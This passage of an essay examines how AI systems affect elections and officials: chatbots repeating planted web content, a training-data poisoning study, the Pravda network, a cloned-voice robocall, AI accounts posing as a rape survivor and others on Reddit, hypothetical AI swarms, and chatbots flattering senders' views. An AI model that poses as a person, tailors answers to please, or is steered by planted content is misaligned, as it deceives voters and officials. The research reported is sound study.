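None of these tests found interference. The failures mostly look like unintentional errors, such as outdated information, confused names, and too much weight on whichever party is talked about most. They are still useful to someone who wants to exploit voters' trust, because an assistant that repeats mistakes from unknown sources will probably repeat deliberate falsehoods from them too.

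ChatGPT placed an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, and the Post traced the error to myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, was surprised. "I'm just a guy with a laptop," he told the reporters, and he corrected the page. Someone who wanted to mislead the county's voters could have caused the same wrong answer by publishing the same page deliberately.

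Frequent mistakes also make deliberate deception harder to detect. The students in Jones and colleagues' study already had trouble telling deception from error, and a voter who has heard that chatbots are unreliable can easily dismiss a deliberately misleading answer as a mistake.

### What voters gain

A carefully built assistant can teach voters where the parties stand. Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and her colleagues recruited nearly 2,900 American voters under 35 who belonged to no party, and had them discuss their priorities with a chatbot designed to give neutral voting information. Macdonald (2026) reports that their understanding of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and about 4 points on others. The conversations had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote.

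That is close to the opposite of the persuasion experiments, in which people's views changed because the chatbot was instructed to change them. Sevi's chatbot had no such instructions, and it drew its answers from a fixed collection of party platforms, speeches and voter guides, so outsiders could not have added material to it by putting up a website.

General-purpose chatbots may do nearly as well. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned British adults to research political issues with a chatbot or by searching the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. Yamil Velez, who worked on both Sevi's chatbot and the stealth persuasion experiment, made a related point to the New York Times. He said one has to ask what voters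 would do without AI, since few of them will spend hours in the county clerk's office.

### How outsiders reach the answers

Early chatbots answered from their training alone, so they had no information about recent events. Current ones search the web and summarise some of the pages they find. Anyone who can publish a page that the search finds can therefore quickly affect the answer. Caucus AI found that newly published Wikipedia content took about 12 minutes to turn up in a chatbot's answer. States United found that Wikipedia supplied 12% of all the links in its test and was the main source for questions about candidates.

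Even a little-known website can influence chatbots' answers. Ben Torres Ezrick, a former technology executive, used AI agents to build the Ballot Brief, a website with profiles of thousands of candidates, hoping that chatbots would read it. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) found that ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. The site credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. The site also merged two Californian candidates called Robert Garcia into one person.

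There is no sign that Ezrick meant to mislead anyone, and he changed how the site works after hearing from the Post. But his success shows how much influence one person can gain over what voters read. OpenAI's response shows that a company can also take that influence away, as ChatGPT's rate fell to 4% after the reporters shared their results. Meanwhile Claude, which relied at first on established non-profit guides, started linking often to the Ballot Brief.

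Such sites do well partly because better ones are missing. Ballotpedia, an election encyclopedia with a team of about 90 people, had been blocking ChatGPT by accident because of faulty security settings. Some newspapers block AI companies on purpose. Chatbots often left out publications with paywalls and those suing AI companies, according to research by Run for Something, a progressive group that recruits candidates, reported by the news outlet NOTUS. For a while, chatbots asked about the Senate race in Mississippi didn't mention the Democrat, apparently because too little well-organised information about the candidate was available. Dewey Square Group, a public-affairs firm, found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards were set up to be easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual ones.

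Evertune, by contrast, found that about 86% of ChatGPT's sources on the midterms were what marketers call earned media, mostly news outlets, compared with 41% across all subjects. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* notes that the public relations firm that commissioned the study is aligned with the Democrats, but the difference in questions probably matters more. Evertune asked about national issues and Georgia's Senate race, which hundreds of journalists were covering, while the Post asked about every race at an address in every county. If that explains the gap, obscure contests are the easiest place to plant material, and the persuasion experiments suggest that voters are also easiest to persuade there.

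Outsiders could also plant material in the text used to train a model, where it might have an effect long after the original page had gone. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on data that included tampered documents. Only about 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase, and larger models needed no more than smaller ones. The experiment did not test whether tampered documents could slant a model's answers to ordinary questions from voters, which would be much harder to teach than gibberish in response to a secret phrase.

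### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant material on a large scale is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. Few people visit the sites, so some researchers suspect that they are aimed at AI systems.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this in March 2025. It took 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked ten major chatbots about each one in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question, and as someone who wanted to spread the claim. Of the 450 answers, about a third repeated the false claim, and 56 linked to the network's articles.

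*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) disputed that conclusion. The researchers questioned four chatbots about claims associated with Russian disinformation. Only 5% of the answers repeated a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site, often to debunk it. These references mostly appeared where reliable outlets had published little on the subject. The researchers therefore blamed gaps in the available sources more than successful manipulation of the models.

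The academic figure is a better guide to what a typical user would see. NewsGuard's figure is closer to a worst case, because its questions concentrated on false claims the network had invented, and a third of them imitated a propagandist.

I don't think gaps and manipulation are competing explanations, though, because a newly invented story always begins in a gap, where no reliable outlet has had any reason to write about it. Whoever invents the story can fill that gap with dozens of copies before the first fact-check appears. The academic result suggests that this works only on narrow subjects and perhaps only for a while, but a false story about one candidate is a narrow subject, and in the last week of a campaign it may only need to work for a few days.

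Later figures from NewsGuard look worse, but they cover false claims in general, not just the network's. The ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers to news questions in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). One likely reason for the rise is that the chatbots had gained web search and stopped declining to answer. A chatbot that says it doesn't know about recent events is less useful, but it is also harder for outsiders to get false claims into its answers. All these tests predate the models that voters were using by the 2026 midterms, so they are a poor guide to how often those models repeated the network's claims.

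### Campaigns that write for chatbots

American campaigns now publish material to influence chatbots' answers, as the Pravda network is suspected of doing covertly, but the campaigns do it openly and their material is mostly true. Marketers call this answer engine optimisation. Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had little information about him. When asked about the primary, one recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, for her focus on small businesses. Lloyd used CampSight, a tool from Run for Something that queries chatbots as voters would and advises candidates on what to change. After he published a question-and-answer page on his website, the chatbots began to connect his personal history to his policies, and the one that had recommended Lakins favoured him.

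This is a single before-and-after comparison for one candidate, and chatbots can give different answers to the same question on the same day. People who work on the subject disagree about how much control campaigns have. Jordan Haines, who leads the team behind CampSight, says they have "an immense amount" in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). Beth Simone Noveck, who studies democracy and AI at Northeastern University, told the New York Times that the models change too unpredictably for anyone to control the process reliably. AI company officials told NOTUS that they train their models to resist manipulation, including by political actors.

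Haines has a product to promote, and the same caution applies to Run for Something's account of Tom Steyer's defeat. Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money on California's primary for governor and came third. The group says in a case study that chatbots ranked him sixth on the cost of living and on education funding, often citing Reddit threads, and that this contributed to his defeat. But the chatbots may only have reflected what Californians already thought of him.

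Some of the methods offered to campaigns go well beyond a candidate's own website. Reuters reporters saw a proposal that the firm Visigent wrote for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Their story, carried by the Jerusalem Post as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, describes a plan to create hundreds of policy pages and citations, buy placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and produce content for YouTube and Reddit. The firm would then keep adjusting the material until the chatbots' answers matched the candidate's platform. Minogue's campaign did not respond to Reuters, and the story does not show that it accepted the plan.

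### Where publicity ends

Lloyd's page is ordinary publicity, since it is true and carries his name. States United recommends that election officials also organise their websites so that AI tools can find and cite them. If only campaigns and propagandists write for chatbots, voters will get worse answers.

Publishing a false page is plainly wrong, whoever does it. True material is harder to judge, because voters care who is speaking as well as whether the facts are right. Suppose a campaign pays a respected local website to publish an accurate, favourable article about its candidate's housing plan. Readers of the website see the word "sponsored" at the top. A voter who asks her assistant about housing may get the article's argument in a neutral tone, with a link to a site she trusts and no mention of the payment, so the advertisement looks like research.

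Reddit raises the same problem. Chatbots cite it because it appears to record what ordinary people think, and CampSight advised Lloyd to post threads there. Readers can take his candidacy into account if he discloses it, but if a consultant posts as a dozen satisfied neighbours, the campaign is exploiting readers' trust in neighbours, even if each post is accurate.

It therefore matters whether the assistant tells voters who the source is. Campaigns can label what they publish, but the AI company decides whether the label reaches the voter. Run for Something Action's *CampSight* tells campaigns that this kind of work is "not advertising" and reaches voters "with information they trust". Those qualities might make it effective, but they are also why a voter might want to know who paid for it.

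Planted pages are easier to expose than a hidden system prompt because they have to be public for a chatbot to find them. Rival campaigns and reporters can ask the same questions, follow the links and look up who runs the sites, as the Post did with the Ballot Brief. But the Post needed thousands of prompts and a data firm's help, and few county races will get that much attention.

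## How are AI systems used to pose as people and crowds that the public trusts?

When an AI system poses as a person, it deceives voters about who is speaking. A voter who reads a planted claim in an AI assistant's answer at least knows that an AI system wrote the answer, and can trust it as much or as little as she trusts AI. If she instead thinks she is listening to a president or reading a neighbour's post, she relies on what she already believes about that president or her neighbours. Impersonation also wrongs the person whose voice or name it uses.

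### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice dismissed Republican tactics as "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite expression of Biden's, and told listeners to save their vote for November. Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election.

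The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, reconstructed the operation in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, and a New Orleans magician used AI to make the recording for $150. Kramer also had the caller ID falsified, which is known as spoofing, to show the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Voters who rang that number to complain would have reached somebody campaigning for the opposite result, because the former chair was leading an effort to get people to write Biden's name on the ballot. Kramer told investigators that he chose the number deliberately, and that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a call from inside the state. The call therefore exploited trust in a local number as well as trust in the president.

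The estimate that the calls reached 25,000 voters, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeat, is probably too high. Kramer asked for roughly 25,000 calls, but the calling company's records show 9,581. The last went out at 7:12 p.m., although Kramer had expected them to continue until about 8:45. He told investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000 likely Democratic voters. The company's figure counts calls, so fewer people may have picked up and listened.

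Lingo Telecom, one of three companies that carried the calls, agreed to a $1 million settlement, half of what the FCC had first sought, according to WBUR (2024). The other two, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation, settled a lawsuit brought by the League of Women Voters, a civic group, by promising measures to prevent similar calls.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, as Ramer reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI, and called the robocall "my one good deed this year". His lawyers pointed out that the national party had not sanctioned the primary, that Biden was not a declared candidate in it, and that the recording never named Biden. The verdict is therefore a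 poor guide to how a jury would treat the same call before an ordinary election.

In November 2025 a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters who had joined the League's lawsuit, and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. He had not appeared in court. He told reporters he would not pay the voters, and has also refused to pay the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

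### Can people tell?

People are bad at telling cloned voices from real ones. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or AI-generated, they correctly identified the clones only about 60% of the time.

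AI-generated video and text are no easier to detect. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers and found that people were right about 57% of the time for video and 52% for text, when guessing would give 50%. AI systems have improved since those experiments, so people may well do worse now. Jones and colleagues found that 94% of participants recognised GPT-5 as an AI, but it was writing long, mathematical answers in a chat window and had no need to hide what it was.

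Voters do not have to rely on their ears and eyes alone, though. The day after the fake Biden call, before the polls opened, the White House confirmed that it was not real. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She denounced it, stayed in and won. Some voters will miss such a denial, but a famous person can issue one quickly and to a large audience, whereas an invented person has no real counterpart to do so.

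### Invented people on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran accounts that posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider.

The researchers, who have remained anonymous, summarised their results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the AI models received only the post. For personalised ones, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

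| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% |
| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

Personalisation added almost nothing, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The gap between AI and humans is large but hard to interpret. The accounts had replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded the 583 that were later deleted. The Decoder counted 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, so it is unclear how much the larger figures depend on which posts the researchers kept. Each AI reply was also picked as the best of 16 drafts, whereas the human figure includes comments that people wrote quickly. Still, the personalised replies did better than 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders.

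The accounts also lied about who they were. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators released with Reddit's permission. In 43%, the account claimed a social, professional or personal identity. One account described being raped at 15, another posed as a trauma counsellor, and a third posed as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. About 65% of the comments appealed to first-hand experience and 75% to outside sources such as studies or laws. Earlier research cited in the paper found that most human counter-arguments on the forum make no claim to authority. The comparison is only rough, because an AI model did the labelling and the human figures come from different discussions.

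These lies may account for some of the deltas. Someone who posts an opinion about sexual assault has good reason to listen to a survivor who disagrees, and may concede a point she would have disputed with another stranger. The Zurich team did not vary the claimed identities at random, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the invented identities. The posters had also asked to have their minds changed, which makes a delta easier to earn than a vote.

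The researchers reported that no user said they suspected the accounts were AI, but the forum's rules seem to discourage users from accusing one another of being fake, which weakens this evidence. Reddit's administrators had already removed some of the accounts for breaking the site's terms, and the moderators listed only 13 of the 34 as still active when they told users about the experiment.

### Why the experiment was condemned

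In an announcement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, profiled them and broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers then switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without deceiving anyone. The researchers had a point about disclosure, though, because OpenAI's method cannot show how people respond when they believe they are talking to a person. They could still have asked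 the moderators for permission, which the moderators said they would have refused. The flaws in the study's design also make its scientific benefit smaller than the researchers claimed.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum's users would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. This loss of trust also harms users who never encountered one of the accounts, because a real survivor who posts there now may have to convince readers that she is not a bot.

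The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review. It first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal, but after Reddit threatened legal action it told 404 Media that the results would not be published (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data (Research Live, *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

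### From single impostors to swarms

The Zurich accounts worked alone. They left 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, so they hardly ever had a chance to back each other up. The accounts in an AI swarm would support one another. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, and that coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write. In this definition, the agents also adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

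Suppose a residents' group is discussing a ballot measure to pay for a tram line, and one operator runs the accounts of three members, Maria, Tom and Grace. Maria, who joined in the spring to ask about a lost cat, worries about the cost. Tom worries about parking. Grace says she used to support the tram. When a real neighbour answers the point about parking, Tom concedes it graciously and Grace brings up noise. The same doubts appear under a local newspaper's article. To a reader, these look like three people with different histories who have separately reached the same view.

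Older networks of automated accounts, or botnets, mostly repeated the same slogans on a schedule. Platforms learned to detect them by looking for accounts that behaved too similarly for it to be a coincidence. A swarm of AI-run accounts that varied its wording, timing and opinions would be much harder to tell from a real local campaign, in which people also suddenly post about the same thing.

### Why agreement among peers persuades

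Readers are usually right to take agreement seriously. Suppose a claim about the tram is as likely to be true as false, and each resident has a 60% chance of judging it correctly. One resident's opinion makes the odds 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, in favour of her view. If 12 residents reach the same conclusion independently, the odds rise to 1.5 to the power of 12, or about 130 to 1. But if one operator writes all 12 opinions, the reader has at most one person's judgement, and has no evidence at all if the operator would have written the same thing whether or not the claim was true.

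Agreement among many people is good evidence only if they formed their views independently, and readers cannot see whether they did. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that the "wisdom of crowds", in which a group's combined judgement beats an expert's, fails without this independence. Real residents who believe the AI swarm also repeat the doubts it spreads in good faith, so the false agreement gradually becomes partly genuine.

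People also use agreement to learn what their community finds acceptable. Someone who supports the tram but thinks all her neighbours oppose it may keep quiet, even if their arguments haven't changed her mind. Other supporters then see even less support. An official who reads the group to find out what residents want would also be misled.

Swarms could also silence a journalist or candidate directly, by sending them thousands of abusive messages that seem to come from unconnected members of the public. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest that the target might withdraw from public life before anyone realised the campaign was artificial.

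They say all these harms would be more likely if platforms reward engagement regardless of who produces it, and that a move to smaller groups or verified news outlets could reduce them. No experiment described here has measured how a real swarm affects a community.

### What researchers have observed

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. It separates four levels of automation, which helps to distinguish what has happened from what might happen.

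| Level | What the AI does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages for human operators | Documented in real campaigns |
| Coordinated personas | Supplies many accounts with separate identities, which people still direct | Documented forerunners, increasingly with AI help |
| Adaptive campaigns | Changes messages and targets in response to the public, with less supervision | Parts of the technology exist, but no clear case at scale |
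| Goal-revising swarms | Also changes the campaign's intermediate goals | Speculative |

The documented operations mostly belong to the first two levels. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had stopped five attempts to use its models for deceptive campaigns. Jaidka and Ahmed note that such operations, which produced comments and fake personas, sometimes failed to gain traction. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and readers in a survey experiment found the articles no less credible. They also cite a report on a pro-government network in Rwanda that used AI to post on X.

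In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University wrote in The New York Times about internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to them, GoLaxy had built a system for producing propaganda tailored to individuals and had collected profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied that it was building a bot network. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do, but they do not show how many people it reached or persuaded, and the company may have exaggerated what its product could do.

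The best measurement of fake accounts' reach predates generative AI. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used people to run fake accounts on Twitter during the US presidential campaign. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite this result and add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so opinions and turnout do not capture all of its aims.

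They argue that AI removes limits on cost and speed that held back such operations. This is probably true of writing posts, but an operation also needs people to pay attention, and cheaper posts do not guarantee that. The Zurich accounts got attention by replying to people who had asked for replies, and together they earned more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. That makes active communities a more promising target for swarms than the general audience of a social network. The Zurich case does not show how often a swarm could get into such a community, or how long it could stay before moderators found it.

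### Mali and Ethiopia

Most research on AI and disinformation concerns the United States and other rich democracies. In Africa, a much smaller share of people could encounter a swarm directly. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Radio was the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries surveyed in 2024 and 2025.

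People who are offline may still encounter a false consensus created online. Journalists, politicians, teachers and religious leaders are more likely than most people to be online, and they pass on what they read there. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues suggest that a false consensus could reach a radio phone-in or a sermon without the clues that might have exposed it. A correction posted online may never reach the same listeners.

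In Mali, state forces, armed groups and foreign governments compete online to define the conflict, and ordinary citizens do much of the reporting. In one survey, about 68% of journalists and media professionals worried about censorship or censored themselves. A swarm of AI-run accounts posing as local witnesses would therefore face few reporters able to check its stories. The researchers chose Mali because they thought such an operation would be especially likely to do harm there, but they do not report finding one.

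Ethiopia's government has organised real people instead. Researchers have documented a "media army", paid activists and influencers, and supporters abroad who repeat its messages. Former officials and pro-government accounts have helped spread AI-generated images, video, voices and music on X and TikTok that promote the country's claim to Red Sea access. Viewers can recognise much of this as propaganda, such as the nationalist music videos. But the same network could easily supply its members with AI-written posts to publish as their own opinions.

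Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues consider campaigns that combine real supporters with AI a more immediate risk than autonomous swarms. A real supporter has an established account, speaks the local language and knows which historical grievances matter, while the AI produces many varied posts. Checking that each account belongs to a human would not expose such a campaign, because every account does. Readers would still be wrong to treat the posts as independent opinions.

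Language models perform much worse in many African languages than in English because there is less data to train them on. An AI posing as a villager in one of these languages is more likely to make mistakes that real villagers notice, but an operator can hire a local speaker to correct the posts. The same shortage of data also weakens the tools that platforms use to find hate speech and coordinated accounts.

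## How can officials be influenced through AI systems?

Changing an election result usually means reaching many voters, but a public decision may depend on a dozen people. In June 2025, the board of southern California's air agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have encouraged a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. The agency regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The rules would have passed if two of the board members who opposed them had voted in favor.

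Officials are short of time and have to decide on many subjects they do not know well, so they depend on advisers, colleagues and the public to tell them what matters. An AI system can take the place of any of these by advising an official, imitating someone she knows, or writing letters in the public's name. Officials have some protection that voters lack, such as staff who check claims and opponents who attack weak ones, but it only helps if somebody realises there is something to check.

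### Ministers and their chatbots

*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, by the campaign and research group AlgorithmWatch, examines how officials in Germany, Switzerland and the UK use chatbots for research, summaries and ideas. The group drew on public registers, freedom-of-information requests, news reports and some small tests of its own, and describes its findings as preliminary.

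The British government's in-house assistant, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. By October the government was retiring it, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot free of charge. The Ministry of Justice has arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use ChatGPT. The Swiss government's assistant, GovGPT, runs on a model from Meta. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried AI on a pension bill and that its suggestions were astonishing, "even down to specific wording". He gave no details of the tool.

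Outsiders know little about what officials ask AI systems. New Scientist magazine used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. There were only seven, and they were fairly simple. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. When people later asked for broader lists of prompts, the government rejected their requests as "vexatious".

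AlgorithmWatch tried the same approach in Germany. It asked for the prompts that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had written in his official capacity. The ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots as minister. But Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unordered ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times.

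Both statements could be true if the ministry regards this use as private. AlgorithmWatch doubts that a digital minister's thinking can fall outside his job, and that seems right. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its own minister, Dorothee Bär. If governments treat such use as private, the public cannot ask to see the conversations most likely to shape a minister's opinions.

The companies that supply these assistants have a stake in some of the answers. Kyle asked an OpenAI product why businesses were not adopting AI faster, and OpenAI sells AI to businesses. Wildberger, who runs the ministry responsible for digital policy, develops his ideas with an Anthropic product. Nothing suggests that either company slanted its answers, but outsiders would have very little evidence with which to check.

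Hidden persuasion might also work better on ministers than it did on voters in the eight-week experiment on basic income. The assistant in that experiment rarely had a natural opportunity to persuade, but a minister who discusses policy with an assistant every day gives it constant opportunities. However, ministers probably know more about their policies and hold firmer views, which should make them harder to persuade. This comparison is partly guesswork because the experiment did not include people making real policy.

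Governments also tend to buy one assistant for many people. If it is biased, it influences everyone who uses it in the same direction. AlgorithmWatch warns that officials who ask similar questions may receive similar answers and mistake this for a consensus. A minister might then hear the same recommendation from three advisers who all got it from the same chatbot. This could happen without anyone intending it, but it would also greatly help someone who wanted to influence officials.

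### When a name changes the answer

Some government guidance advises officials to tell a chatbot who the answer is for. AlgorithmWatch tested the effect of this. In one test, it asked a chatbot to help a policy analyst answer emails from two politicians' offices before a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. Both offices wanted to know what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot's answer to the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, was that the case for strong regulation was better supported, while its answer to the office of Merz, of the centre-right CDU, was that the case against sweeping regulation was better supported. It gave both answers with "medium" confidence.

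AlgorithmWatch attributes this to switching the politician, but the emails differed in more than the name. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, while Merz's office wrote that it worried about the burden on companies. The prompt also told the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The reversal may therefore be ordinary sycophancy towards the sender's stated opinion, and an unknown sender with the same opinion might have got the same answer. It would be a serious problem either way, because both offices asked for evidence and received support for what they already thought.

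In the second test, the chatbot rated the strength of an argument that Switzerland should reconsider nuclear power, from 0 (invalid) to 1 (compelling). Only the named source changed. The argument scored 0.78 when attributed to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, a university research institute, and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The chatbot gave the lower score because it found it "highly implausible" that the foundation would say this. Many people would instead take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded an opponent.

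These small tests were chosen to illustrate what can happen, and they do not show how often it happens. AlgorithmWatch reports that similar changes to a prompt sometimes made no difference. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes 26 of these audits, run by Michele Loi, who co-wrote the AlgorithmWatch study. In most of them, the chatbot rated the same argument attributed to several sources in a single conversation, so an earlier rating could influence a later one. In eight of the audits, the ratings did not change at all.

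Loi then ran a better test, registered in advance. He paired arguments with sources that people would expect to take different positions, and obtained each rating in a separate request so that earlier ratings could not affect it. This produced 2,976 usable ratings from five chat models and one automated evaluator. The table shows the average ratings that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave two arguments about American AI policy when they were attributed to CODEPINK (a left-wing anti-war group) and to College Republicans.

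| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Based on national security | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Based on civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Only the national-security argument scored higher when attributed to College Republicans, whereas a general preference for that group should have raised both scores. The effect of the source therefore depended on the argument, which fits the idea that the model penalises arguments that are unusual for the group they are attributed to. Loi did not test the arguments without a named source, so the gap could also come from extra credit for College Republicans. The effect also varied by model, and GPT-4o showed little sign of it on any pair Loi tested.

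Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had already found something similar with nationalities. In one of their examples, described by Loi, a statement supporting Taiwan's independence received 85% agreement when it had no named source and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to agree with the Chinese government.

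An assistant should not ignore sources. Loi argues that when a reader cannot check a claim directly, it is reasonable to consider who is making it and what they stand to gain. But the answers from the models he examined confused whether a group had really said something with whether the argument was sound. In different conversations, the same model's answers also supported opposite rules about whether sources should count.

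If a chatbot favours arguments from respected sources, a lobbyist could exploit this without access to the chatbot. Suppose a gas company wants to weaken a regulation and knows that a ministry uses a chatbot to summarise consultation responses. It could pay a respected institute to submit the company's argument, and the chatbot might then describe the argument as stronger than it would have under the company's own name. Lobbyists already use this tactic to impress human readers. But an official who reads the submission can ask why the institute cares about gas, while one who reads only the summary may never learn that the institute's name affected how the chatbot described the argument.

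### Where the model knows too little

Legislators can judge a human adviser by her past work and political connections. Lucau and Voicu (2026) point out in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* that legislators have no comparable way to judge a language model, because they cannot inspect the data and training that shaped its advice. The researchers tested six models on 15 Romanian legislative proposals, each with an official memorandum explaining its sponsors' reasons. They showed the models only the proposed changes and asked for the most likely explanation five times per proposal. Another AI model then compared these explanations with the real memoranda.

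The three models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored above 4.6 out of 5 for overall closeness, while three open models from Meta scored between 3.75 and 4. All six did well on routine proposals, such as those that copy a European Union directive into national law, but on politically unusual proposals they invented plausible-sounding reasons with no basis in the memoranda. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, often identified the right kind of argument but supported it with made-up article numbers or wrong dates.

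Lucau and Voicu conclude that the main danger for legislators is a model's ignorance of local context rather than a stable political bias. Their experiment is a limited test of that claim, since it covered only 15 proposals and the prompt asked the models to guess, which made some invention inevitable. A model can also reproduce the official reasons for a law without giving good advice about it, because the sponsors may have left out their real reasons. No legislator used the models' answers to make a decision.

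Still, outsiders may be able to influence a model's answers on topics where information is scarce, as they seem to have done with Russian disinformation. If a legislator asks about an unusual bill in a small country and the model has few sources to draw on, some well-placed pages from an interested party could greatly affect the answer. Neither study tested this directly.

### From advice to decisions

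AlgorithmWatch opens its study with an extreme case of possible influence. In April 2025, the Trump administration announced tariffs with very high rates for some extremely poor countries. Observers worked out a formula that would produce these rates and found that several chatbots suggested the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. The chatbots also warned that the formula was far too simple.

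AlgorithmWatch admits that it cannot prove that the administration used a chatbot. An official looking for a simple formula could have arrived at the same one as the chatbots without help. Even if the claim were true, it would show that officials trusted a chatbot too much, and nobody in this account had steered the chatbots towards the formula.

Albania's government presents an AI system called Diella as a minister and designed it to handle public procurement, the buying of goods and services with public money. AlgorithmWatch mentions a lawsuit alleging that the government used an Albanian actress's likeness for Diella without her consent, but gives no details of how the system works. If such a system chose who won contracts, someone who could change its instructions could influence the outcome without persuading an official. They would have a financial motive, because each contract is worth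 money to the company that wins it. The risk depends on how much people check the system's choices before the government signs.

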